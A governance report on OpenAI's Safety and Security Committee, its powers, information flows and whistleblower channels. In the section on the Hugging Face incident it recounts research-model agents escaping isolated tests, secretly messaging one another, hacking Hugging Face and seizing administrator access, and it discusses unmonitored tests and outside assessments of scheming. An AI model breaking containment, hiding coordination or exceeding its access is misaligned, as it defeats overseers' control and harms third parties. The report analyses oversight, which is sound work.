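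The committee could be using consultants or borrowed PBC employees without announcing it. If it isn't, a few part-time directors are supervising a company that can train and test several advanced models at once. They can ask good questions about a release executives bring them, but they would struggle to follow what happens between releases, which is when OpenAI's worst known safety failure occurred.

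### How the models reached Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran many of them in isolated environments, where they were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, found ways to do both.

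In July, OpenAI tested the models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards turned down. Agents that could not solve their assigned problems looked for the answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private material. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

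OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

- On May 12, an agent left its first message for other agents. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen such messages and some forbidden internet access.
- On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team fixed some of the weaknesses and happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed within days.
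- On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day.

The people leading the response in early July did not know about the messages or understand what they meant, although another team had seen them weeks before. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

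OpenAI also used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run them on these tests. When it ran the monitors on the records afterwards, it concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Part-time directors could not have detected any of this themselves, but they could have asked which training runs and tests had no monitoring. In March, OpenAI had publicly stressed the value of monitoring models used inside the company, so a director might easily have assumed that the monitors also covered the most dangerous tests. The question would have been within the committee's remit, since OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) covers safety processes during development as well as after release.

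However, the committee's clearest power, over releases, would have been useless because OpenAI was testing the main model involved internally, not releasing it. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of 15 states demanding more openness mistakenly complains that OpenAI "released" this experimental model in July. To stop the tests, the SSC would have had to rely on its less clearly defined right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security.

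### What the committee knew

There is no public evidence that anyone told the SSC about the warning signs in May and June. The committee probably did not know about them, since even the leaders handling the July outage had not understood them. It may have heard about the outage, but staff believed they had fixed the problem, so it would not have seemed like a matter for directors.

More is known about the committee's role after the attack. When OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21, it said it was tightening its security controls, accepting slower research as a result, and was "regularly briefing" the SSC on the controls "and their impact". If "impact" included the slowdown in research, the directors had to be careful how they used that information. Slower research may reduce OpenAI's earnings, and the directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests in a safety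 decision.

Three days later, a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Brockman had avoided journalists' questions the day before because the investigation was still under way. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) said it would discuss the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group.

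"Oversight" could mean that the directors set the questions, met the investigators and read the raw evidence, or that executives told them how the work was going. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, studied the models' behavior and published their own report. These outside checks were valuable to the public, but OpenAI described itself, rather than the committee, as working with the investigators. The committee would have been in a stronger position if it had hired some of the investigators itself, because part of their job was to examine executives' mistakes.

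In its summary of the findings, published on August 26, OpenAI does not mention the SSC or say whether the promised discussion with the committee took place or changed anything. OpenAI promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

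Directors have no useful role in a 30-minute emergency. But OpenAI took days to resume testing in July, which left time to call Kolter, and resuming turned out to be one of the most damaging decisions. A rule requiring staff to notify the SSC's chair of every severe alert, and to get the committee's approval before restarting after a serious incident, would be a small burden, yet OpenAI's summary contains no such rule.

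Not For Private Gain argues that the attack raises doubts about whether the PBC's directors followed the mission-only rule. The incident is weak evidence that they broke it, because nobody has shown that a director weighed profits against safety or made any decision about the tests. It is much better evidence that information about serious problems did not reach the committee, which can't use its powers on problems it doesn't know about.

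### The decision to release Astra

In August, while still investigating the attack, OpenAI slowed development of Astra because the model might have Critical hacking ability. Astra had no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

Besides pausing some training runs, OpenAI kept many other projects involving Astra or hacking on hold until they met a stricter security standard. The company said this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI does not credit the committee with any of these decisions, and they cannot be either of the two formal requests Kolter testified about, because he testified three months earlier.

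Executives may have decided to pause without any pressure from directors. OpenAI presented the slowdown as a normal use of the Preparedness Framework, and compared it with its preparations in June 2025 for models that were approaching the High level in biology. If directors applied no pressure, the pause is to the executives' credit but is little evidence about the SSC. The pause also shows that OpenAI can withstand a short delay to a major model, which supports the view that a board could impose one more easily than it could dismiss Altman, although a delay is easier to carry out when executives choose it than when they oppose it.

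Releasing Astra was the harder decision. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack and run without the normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still did not refuse about one in 12 of the forbidden requests, so OpenAI was relying on its other safeguards, including automated filters and limits on who could use the model's most advanced abilities.

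A committee could reasonably have either approved the release or asked for more time based on this evidence. Kolter, an expert on defeating such refusals, might have asked how quickly skilled attackers could find the requests that got past them, and whether the other safeguards would stop those attackers.

OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the Critical rating, which left little time for a late objection. The directors may well have seen the evidence earlier, especially if the briefings that began in July continued. If they received the final assessment only when the public did, they had two days to read it, question the staff and vote.

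The SSC should have cared at least as much about restarting the large training run, which was meant to produce future, presumably more capable, versions of Astra. OpenAI said it had added new security requirements first, but did not say who outside management, if anyone, had agreed they were sufficient.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and the SSC on September 9, six days after releasing Astra. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) quotes Taylor praising Christiano's work as "rigorous and focused on the hardest questions".

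The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The 2025 agreement guaranteed this access only to the committee's chair, so OpenAI gave more access than it had to. Two directors with no seat on the PBC's board can now hear its plans and discuss them afterwards. If none of the four earlier members has left, the committee now has five members and can no longer split evenly.

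In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He thought developers should improve their safeguards, "including slowing development as necessary", and that the other members of the SSC took the danger seriously. Given these views, he would probably be willing to consider a delay.

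Some readers of the statement were doubtful. One had resigned from Constellation, a community of AI safety researchers, in protest at Christiano's decision, and argued that ties to OpenAI had made such researchers act with less integrity. Another asked whether Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021, since the committee might need a member willing to speak out. He confirmed that he had signed the company's standard agreement and said he held no OpenAI equity. Without equity, he is more independent than a director who would gain from a higher share price.

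Another commenter made the more basic objection that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, whereas the SSC is best known for its power to delay releases. Christiano himself worries about AI systems that speed up AI research inside the laboratory, and about training that rewards models for pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The committee's clearest power may therefore come too late for the dangers he thinks are most serious.

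Christiano also asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the committee he joined by that standard, because it does not publish its decisions. The public record does not show whether he is persuading executives to make important changes or losing every argument.

Critics also saw a public relations motive. *OpenAI Report Card* noted that the appointment came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices and about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI probably wanted to calm its critics, but this does not make Christiano less qualified. The appointment also met the deadline, at least under Delaware's wording.

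*OpenAI Report Card* criticizes another director, Adam D'Angelo, more strongly. It says that D'Angelo, who joined the SSC when it began, personally holds equity in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the 2025 agreement. Altman and Brockman reportedly hold equity in Cerebras too. D'Angelo might gain if OpenAI grew faster and bought more chips, so his stake could matter when the committee decides whether to slow development. There is no evidence that the stake has influenced his work on the committee.

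### Outside assessors inside the company

On September 12, Altman pledged to give independent safety researchers the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar promise. OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included time for the company to fix problems before assessors published them. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

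| Organization | What it will assess | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, followed by two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within agreed access to that run |
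| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

These assessments could help the SSC a great deal because they cover training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The same reasoning applies to a committee that examines models only shortly before release. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it offers this kind of testing, but OpenAI's account of the incident supports it.

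However, the assessors will not have the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes an on-site program with separate rules on scope, disclosure and conflicts of interest, in which each organization receives what it and OpenAI agree it needs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but agreed that the program did not meet the pledge. He noted that OpenAI had linked the program to commitments under a White House accord rather than to what Altman had said in September.

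OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo may explain publicly how these limits affected its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. This right should at least stop OpenAI from presenting a heavily restricted assessment as a complete one.

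The company and an assessor could easily disagree about whether a passage is confidential or merely embarrassing. OpenAI's protocols cover oversight and dispute resolution, but it is unclear whether the SSC has any part in settling such disputes. Executives would be judging criticism of their own work, so the committee would be a sensible choice. Its members must consider only the mission when they decide on safety matters, and they can read confidential evidence without making it public.

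The directors would gain even more from receiving the full reports before OpenAI removes anything. Since before the 2023 crisis, they have lacked technical experts who do not answer to Altman, and the assessors could partly fill that gap. But Apollo's assessment lasts four months, running into 2027, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a short initial exercise. The SSC will need a permanent arrangement if it wants this kind of evidence about every important training run.

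### The advocates' scorecard

In early September 2026, five advocates published a table rating OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in the 2025 agreements. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail work for Encode AI. They had campaigned against the restructuring as part of Not For Private Gain, so they were not neutral, but they credited OpenAI where they found evidence of compliance.

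They rated OpenAI compliant on five commitments and "presumed compliant" on eight more, mostly because they had found no sign of a breach. They called it potentially noncompliant on three, partially compliant on one and uncertain on another. Two deadlines had not yet passed. The ratings that matter most for the board's oversight of safety were these:

| Commitment | Rating in early September | Basis or later development |
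|---|---|---|
| The SSC can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
| The SSC has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has not revealed the contract's terms |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| The PBC gives the nonprofit enough staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | No publicly known oversight staff |
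| Most PBC directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Altman is the only executive, but others have business ties |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | To be determined | Christiano joined on September 9 |
| The PBC publishes an annual report on its mission | To be determined | Not published by early September |

The rating on halting releases is generous. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has requested and received delays, but not that it could stop a release if executives refused. The rating on the mission-only rule is perhaps too harsh, because we can't tell from a serious safety failure what the directors considered. On independence, the PBC's board decides under the agreement whether a director's outside interests are a problem, so OpenAI could comply with the wording even if the advocates are right about the conflicts.

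Recent appointments show why the advocates were worried. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, whose companies are both OpenAI customers, to both boards. They may be good directors, but their appointments gave the PBC's board two more business leaders and did nothing to separate the nonprofit's board from it. OpenAI made progress on that separation only with Christiano's appointment in September.

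The first annual report was due around the end of October, a year after the recapitalization. It is unclear whether OpenAI met this deadline. The advocates had asked the company to disclose in the report when the SSC had delayed models, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, and how much money and staff it had. OpenAI could publish most of this without exposing commercial secrets. But the agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so the company could comply by describing its grants and products without mentioning the committee.

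## How can employees bring safety concerns to the board?

OpenAI's employees can report safety concerns anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line, but the company's compliance team reads each report first and decides whether to send it to the directors. Since January 2026, California law has also required OpenAI to share certain safety reports with directors at least once a quarter. Employees may still be afraid to speak up, because OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in 2024 and 2026 over how they allegedly handled information. OpenAI has denied firing researchers for raising safety concerns.

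### Warnings that stopped with executives

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI then added no security measures. The New York Times saw the messages and published the story on September 29. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced the story's opening paragraphs.

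The employees seem to have found the right problem, because OpenAI was not running its automated monitors on the tests that led to the attack. There is no public evidence that anyone forwarded the warning to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). To do so, the executives who received it would have had to relay a criticism of their own decision.

If executives believe a warning is exaggerated, directors who rely on them hear only that there is no serious problem and can't judge the warning themselves. In 2023 the outside directors heard concerns directly because Sutskever and Murati approached them privately. A board can't count on senior executives doing that again, especially after the attempt to remove Altman failed.

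There are also good reasons not to send every complaint to the board. Researchers often disagree about risk, and some reports will be wrong or come from people with a grudge. Part-time directors need someone to sort the reports. But if that person answers to the executives whose decisions employees are questioning, the directors may learn little more than the executives would have told them.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

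Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, took security concerns to directors without using a formal channel. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or research secrets. He first showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders, then sent it to a couple of directors after a major security incident. By his account, the directors pressed management about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning for involving the board.

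OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, along with Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company suspected both men of leaking information. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the men had allegedly leaked.

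Aschenbrenner told Patel that his alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive details. He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised had not led to his departure, and she disputed his description of the company's security.

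Both sides agree that he raised concerns about security and that OpenAI later dismissed him. His word is the only public evidence for the formal warning and for what OpenAI told him when it fired him. He has an obvious interest in presenting the dismissal as retaliation, and OpenAI has an interest in denying it. If he is right about the warning, OpenAI punished an employee for giving directors information they found useful enough to act on. That would be a serious problem for the board even if the alleged leak fully justified his dismissal.

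### The exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* recounted that those who refused could lose all their vested equity. Employees had already earned this stake in the company, and because OpenAI was growing so fast, it could be most of what they owned.

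These terms mattered to the board because former employees can be especially useful sources. They know how the company works, and their managers can no longer fire them. Someone who resigned over a safety problem might have wanted to warn the directors, or the public if the directors did nothing. With so much money at stake, many would have decided to do neither.

Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. The signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he had read or remembered the terms. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the ban on criticizing the company unless the ban was mutual. Todor Markov, one of the former employees who tried to join the Musk case, said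 in his 2025 declaration that Altman had "directly lied" to staff about how much he knew. Goldman reported that OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

### The "right to warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share that knowledge with governments. According to Tom's Guide, they wrote that whistleblower protections were not enough because they deal mainly with illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the employees were not yet regulated.

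The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism over risks, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other ways of raising concerns fail. Whistleblowers Blog's *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections* lists several of these demands. The letter also asked for a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. *Call on AI companies*, a later appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes this request.

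If the process were verifiably anonymous, employees could check that it protected their identity and would not have to trust their employer. Including regulators and an independent organization in the process would also help if the directors ignored a report.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The board had announced the hotline in March 2024 with the results of the WilmerHale review, and OpenAI (2026) says the Integrity Line opened that April. But OpenAI had not promised that the hotline's reports would reach the board. The committee was a poor substitute in June 2024 because Altman and several senior managers still sat on it and would have received any complaints about themselves.

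### Complaints to Washington

The following month, whistleblowers took the matter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a letter obtained by The Washington Post, they alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have penalized workers for raising concerns with federal regulators. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they also alleged that the agreements made workers waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation. The SEC can pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects with their help, which matters to people who may lose their jobs for coming forward.

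In their letter that July, senators asked OpenAI whether it would stop enforcing permanent bans on criticism and how it dealt with employees' concerns about safety and cybersecurity. Warren and Trahan then asked Altman about the company's whistleblower protections and conflict-of-interest rules to help them decide whether federal intervention might be necessary.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, credits OpenAI with publishing its policy when other AI companies had not, but notes that the exit agreements had already become public by then.

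### How a report travels

Under OpenAI's first published policy on raising concerns (OpenAI, 2024), employees could report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the Integrity Line. The company had a process for sending certain kinds of misconduct reports straight to the board's Audit Committee. But it treated concerns about research plans and launches as disagreements over business or policy, and referred them to "the appropriate teams" responsible for the subject. A researcher's complaint that a launch was unsafe could therefore go back to the people planning the launch.

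OpenAI revised the policy on January 12, 2026. The new version has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns and lists the SSC as a possible recipient. Suppose an employee who tests models believes managers have cut short a biological weapons evaluation to meet a release date. OpenAI (2026) encourages her to discuss this with colleagues first, but she can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. The policy does not give her a way to write to the SSC directly.

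She chooses to report anonymously through the Integrity Line. Compliance manages the line and can use it to ask her questions while she remains anonymous. OpenAI says it can't use the report's metadata to identify her, but the contents might, because only a few people may know enough about the test to have written it. The 2024 policy banned staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters, but the main text of the new policy does not repeat the ban.

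Compliance then discusses the report with "relevant subject matter experts". It checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not whether the decision is correct. If satisfied, it can end the review. Otherwise, it may send the concern, "as appropriate", to senior leadership, which includes Altman; the Safety Advisory Group, whose members Leadership appoints; or the SSC. The directors see the report only if Compliance decides they should.

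The experts Compliance consults could be the same people who shortened the test. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest when it assigns a misconduct report, but makes no such promise for safety concerns. It also says a safety review is not a formal investigation. Compliance will tell the employee when it has finished, but sets no deadline.

An employee might get a more thorough response by alleging misconduct than by raising a safety concern. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and, except in unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. An investigator collects documents and interviews people, and the company may notify the Audit Committee about serious allegations. Intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies count as misconduct, but the policy lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern. Which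 process handles a report could therefore depend on whether the employee can show that managers broke the rules on purpose, which she probably can't know.

A less formal procedure makes sense for safety concerns because experts can disagree about a test without anyone having done anything wrong, and formally investigating every dispute would make people defensive. OpenAI could keep the procedure informal and still send the SSC a list of all safety reports, including those Compliance closed. The directors could then ask about any that worried them.

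The policy describes the SSC as a committee of the company's board, but the committee had belonged to the nonprofit since the recapitalization. This is probably careless drafting, since OpenAI is unlikely to have created a second committee with the same name. Still, an employee with a complaint about the company's management should be able to tell which board would hear it.

OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and tells employees that they may go to Congress, regulators or the California attorney general without informing the company. But AIWI warns that a company's internal policy does not create legally enforceable rights unless it explicitly says so and the employment contract does not cancel them. AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower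 laws. This shows that employees who report internally can still face retaliation, but not that they face more risk than those who go to a regulator, because most people probably try their employer first.

### What SB 53 requires

California's AI safety act, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and provides rights that do not depend on OpenAI's policy. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report anonymously if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The developer must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

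Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* names SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act as laws that specifically require whistleblower protections. OpenAI's revised policy cites SB 53 and refers employees to the California attorney general's hotline, but it does not mention monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may provide both under internal procedures, so the omission does not prove that it is breaking the law. However, employees reading the policy would not learn that the law gives some of them a guaranteed route to the directors.

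| Subject | Policy of October 2024 | Policy of January 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Officers, employees and extended workers | The same people and others who provide services to OpenAI | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Who reviews a safety concern | The teams responsible for the subject | Compliance, with subject experts | The developer decides |
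| Updates | Case by case | When the review ends | Every month |
| When directors hear of it | In certain cases of alleged misconduct | If Compliance escalates it | At least every quarter |

SB 53 refers to the developer's directors, who at OpenAI are presumably the PBC's directors, not those who sit only on the nonprofit's board. The October 2025 agreement with California entitles the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, to any information the PBC's directors receive about AI safety and security, so he should receive the quarterly reports even though he is not a PBC director.

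A quarter is a long time at OpenAI, which released Astra in 2026 less than a month after deciding it might be Critical. Even under the law, the two employees' warning about monitoring might not have reached the directors, because the employees emailed executives instead of using an anonymous channel. If they had used one, OpenAI could still have argued that gaps in monitoring were not a danger the law covers, although an employee needs only a good-faith belief to make a report.

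SB 53 also bans retaliation against the employees it covers and lets them sue. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not explicitly protect conversations with outside safety researchers. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

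### Three dismissals

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside organizations studying it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. At first, OpenAI said only that the three had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

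The researchers gave their own explanations a week later. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she had opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

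Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can still read the systems' written reasoning to follow what they are doing. He said he had coordinated this work with directors and senior executives and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

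Press reports describe another possible reason for the firings. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a letter from members of Congress for this account. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI or being the source for a September article in The Information about Astra's design.

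On October 9, OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard when the company dismissed him.

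OpenAI may have had a legitimate case. Under its January 2026 policy, it was already misconduct to use unapproved communication channels or disclose confidential information to outsiders. Disappearing messages also make it hard for a company to establish what its employees shared, or for the employees to prove their innocence. But the researchers say staff were still working out the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. If so, "clear policies" may be an exaggeration, at least in Korbak's case.

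Members of Congress called the three dismissed researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which is disputable. By their own account, they were working with outside experts as part of their jobs, not reporting wrongdoing. Nobody has shown that OpenAI punished them for using the Integrity Line or contacting a director. The dismissals could still discourage employees from doing either. An employee who doesn't know which rule the researchers broke can't easily tell whether a similar conversation, or a blunt memo to the board, could also lead to dismissal.

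### The letter to the committee

On October 8, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter addressed to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work as they had before. They also mentioned rumors about "a shared board-level memo", which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

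In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside assessors into the company, to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They also wanted the letter to circulate among the staff. The letter does not ask the SSC to reinstate them or review their dismissals.

The dismissed researchers' claim that their colleagues are afraid is plausible, though they no longer worked at the company and had reason to stress the harm their dismissals caused. OpenAI's staff had been fairly outspoken until then. According to the letter, 394 of them had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it announced agreements with four organizations,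 including METR.

OpenAI answered the letter publicly the next day, but the SSC does not appear to have replied. The committee may have questioned executives privately, and there are good reasons not to discuss personnel files in public. It could still tell employees whether it had examined the evidence and whether they could contact it without going through Compliance, without breaching confidentiality. Dismissals matter to the SSC because it oversees the company's safety processes, which depend on staff being willing to report problems.

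On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had allegedly shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and requested answers by November 13. According to Constantin, they also complained that OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives before the Hugging Face attack.

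## Can a corporate board credibly oversee the safety of frontier AI?

A board can credibly oversee safety at a frontier AI company if it gets reliable information, is independent of management, has enough time and staff, can intervene without causing a crisis, and answers to someone outside the company. OpenAI has made the most progress on the board's ability to intervene, because its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release without dismissing anyone. The committee's access to information and its staffing look much weaker. Some critics doubt that any board can resist the pressure for profit, while two Harvard researchers worry that directors with a mission will intervene too forcefully and defeat their own purpose.

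### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley argued in an essay for The Economist on May 26, 2024, that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They also stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that they considered Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff bad signs. Business Insider reported that they concluded governments must regulate AI companies.

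Their argument generalizes from one case, in which they themselves made serious mistakes. A board that had tested its evidence and prepared a successor might have survived. But a safeguard isn't reliable if it works only when part-time directors make no mistakes during a crisis.

Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers replied within days. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* quotes them rejecting the former directors' claims about OpenAI and noting that their first step had been to commission an outside review. According to Benzinga's *Larry Summers, Bret Taylor Defend Sam Altman As 'Highly Forthcoming'*, they said the reviewer, WilmerHale, had found no safety concerns that justified removing Altman, and they called him "highly forthcoming". They also agreed that AI needs effective regulation.

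Their reply is mostly a defense of Altman. They had worked with him for six months, so their opinion has some value, although they wrote it two years before Murati and others accused him under oath of dishonesty. The reply does little to answer the structural argument, because a board that can oversee only a candid chief executive offers little protection against one who isn't. Summers left the board in November 2025 over his ties to Jeffrey Epstein (Metz 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*).

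Since both sides wanted regulation, they disagreed mainly about how far to trust the board where regulation is missing or slow.

### Drift toward profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains the process. A bidder offers shareholders a high price because it plans to drop a costly commitment. Many shareholders may dislike the plan, but each holds too few shares to affect the outcome, so they feel no responsibility for it and sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and drop the commitment themselves.

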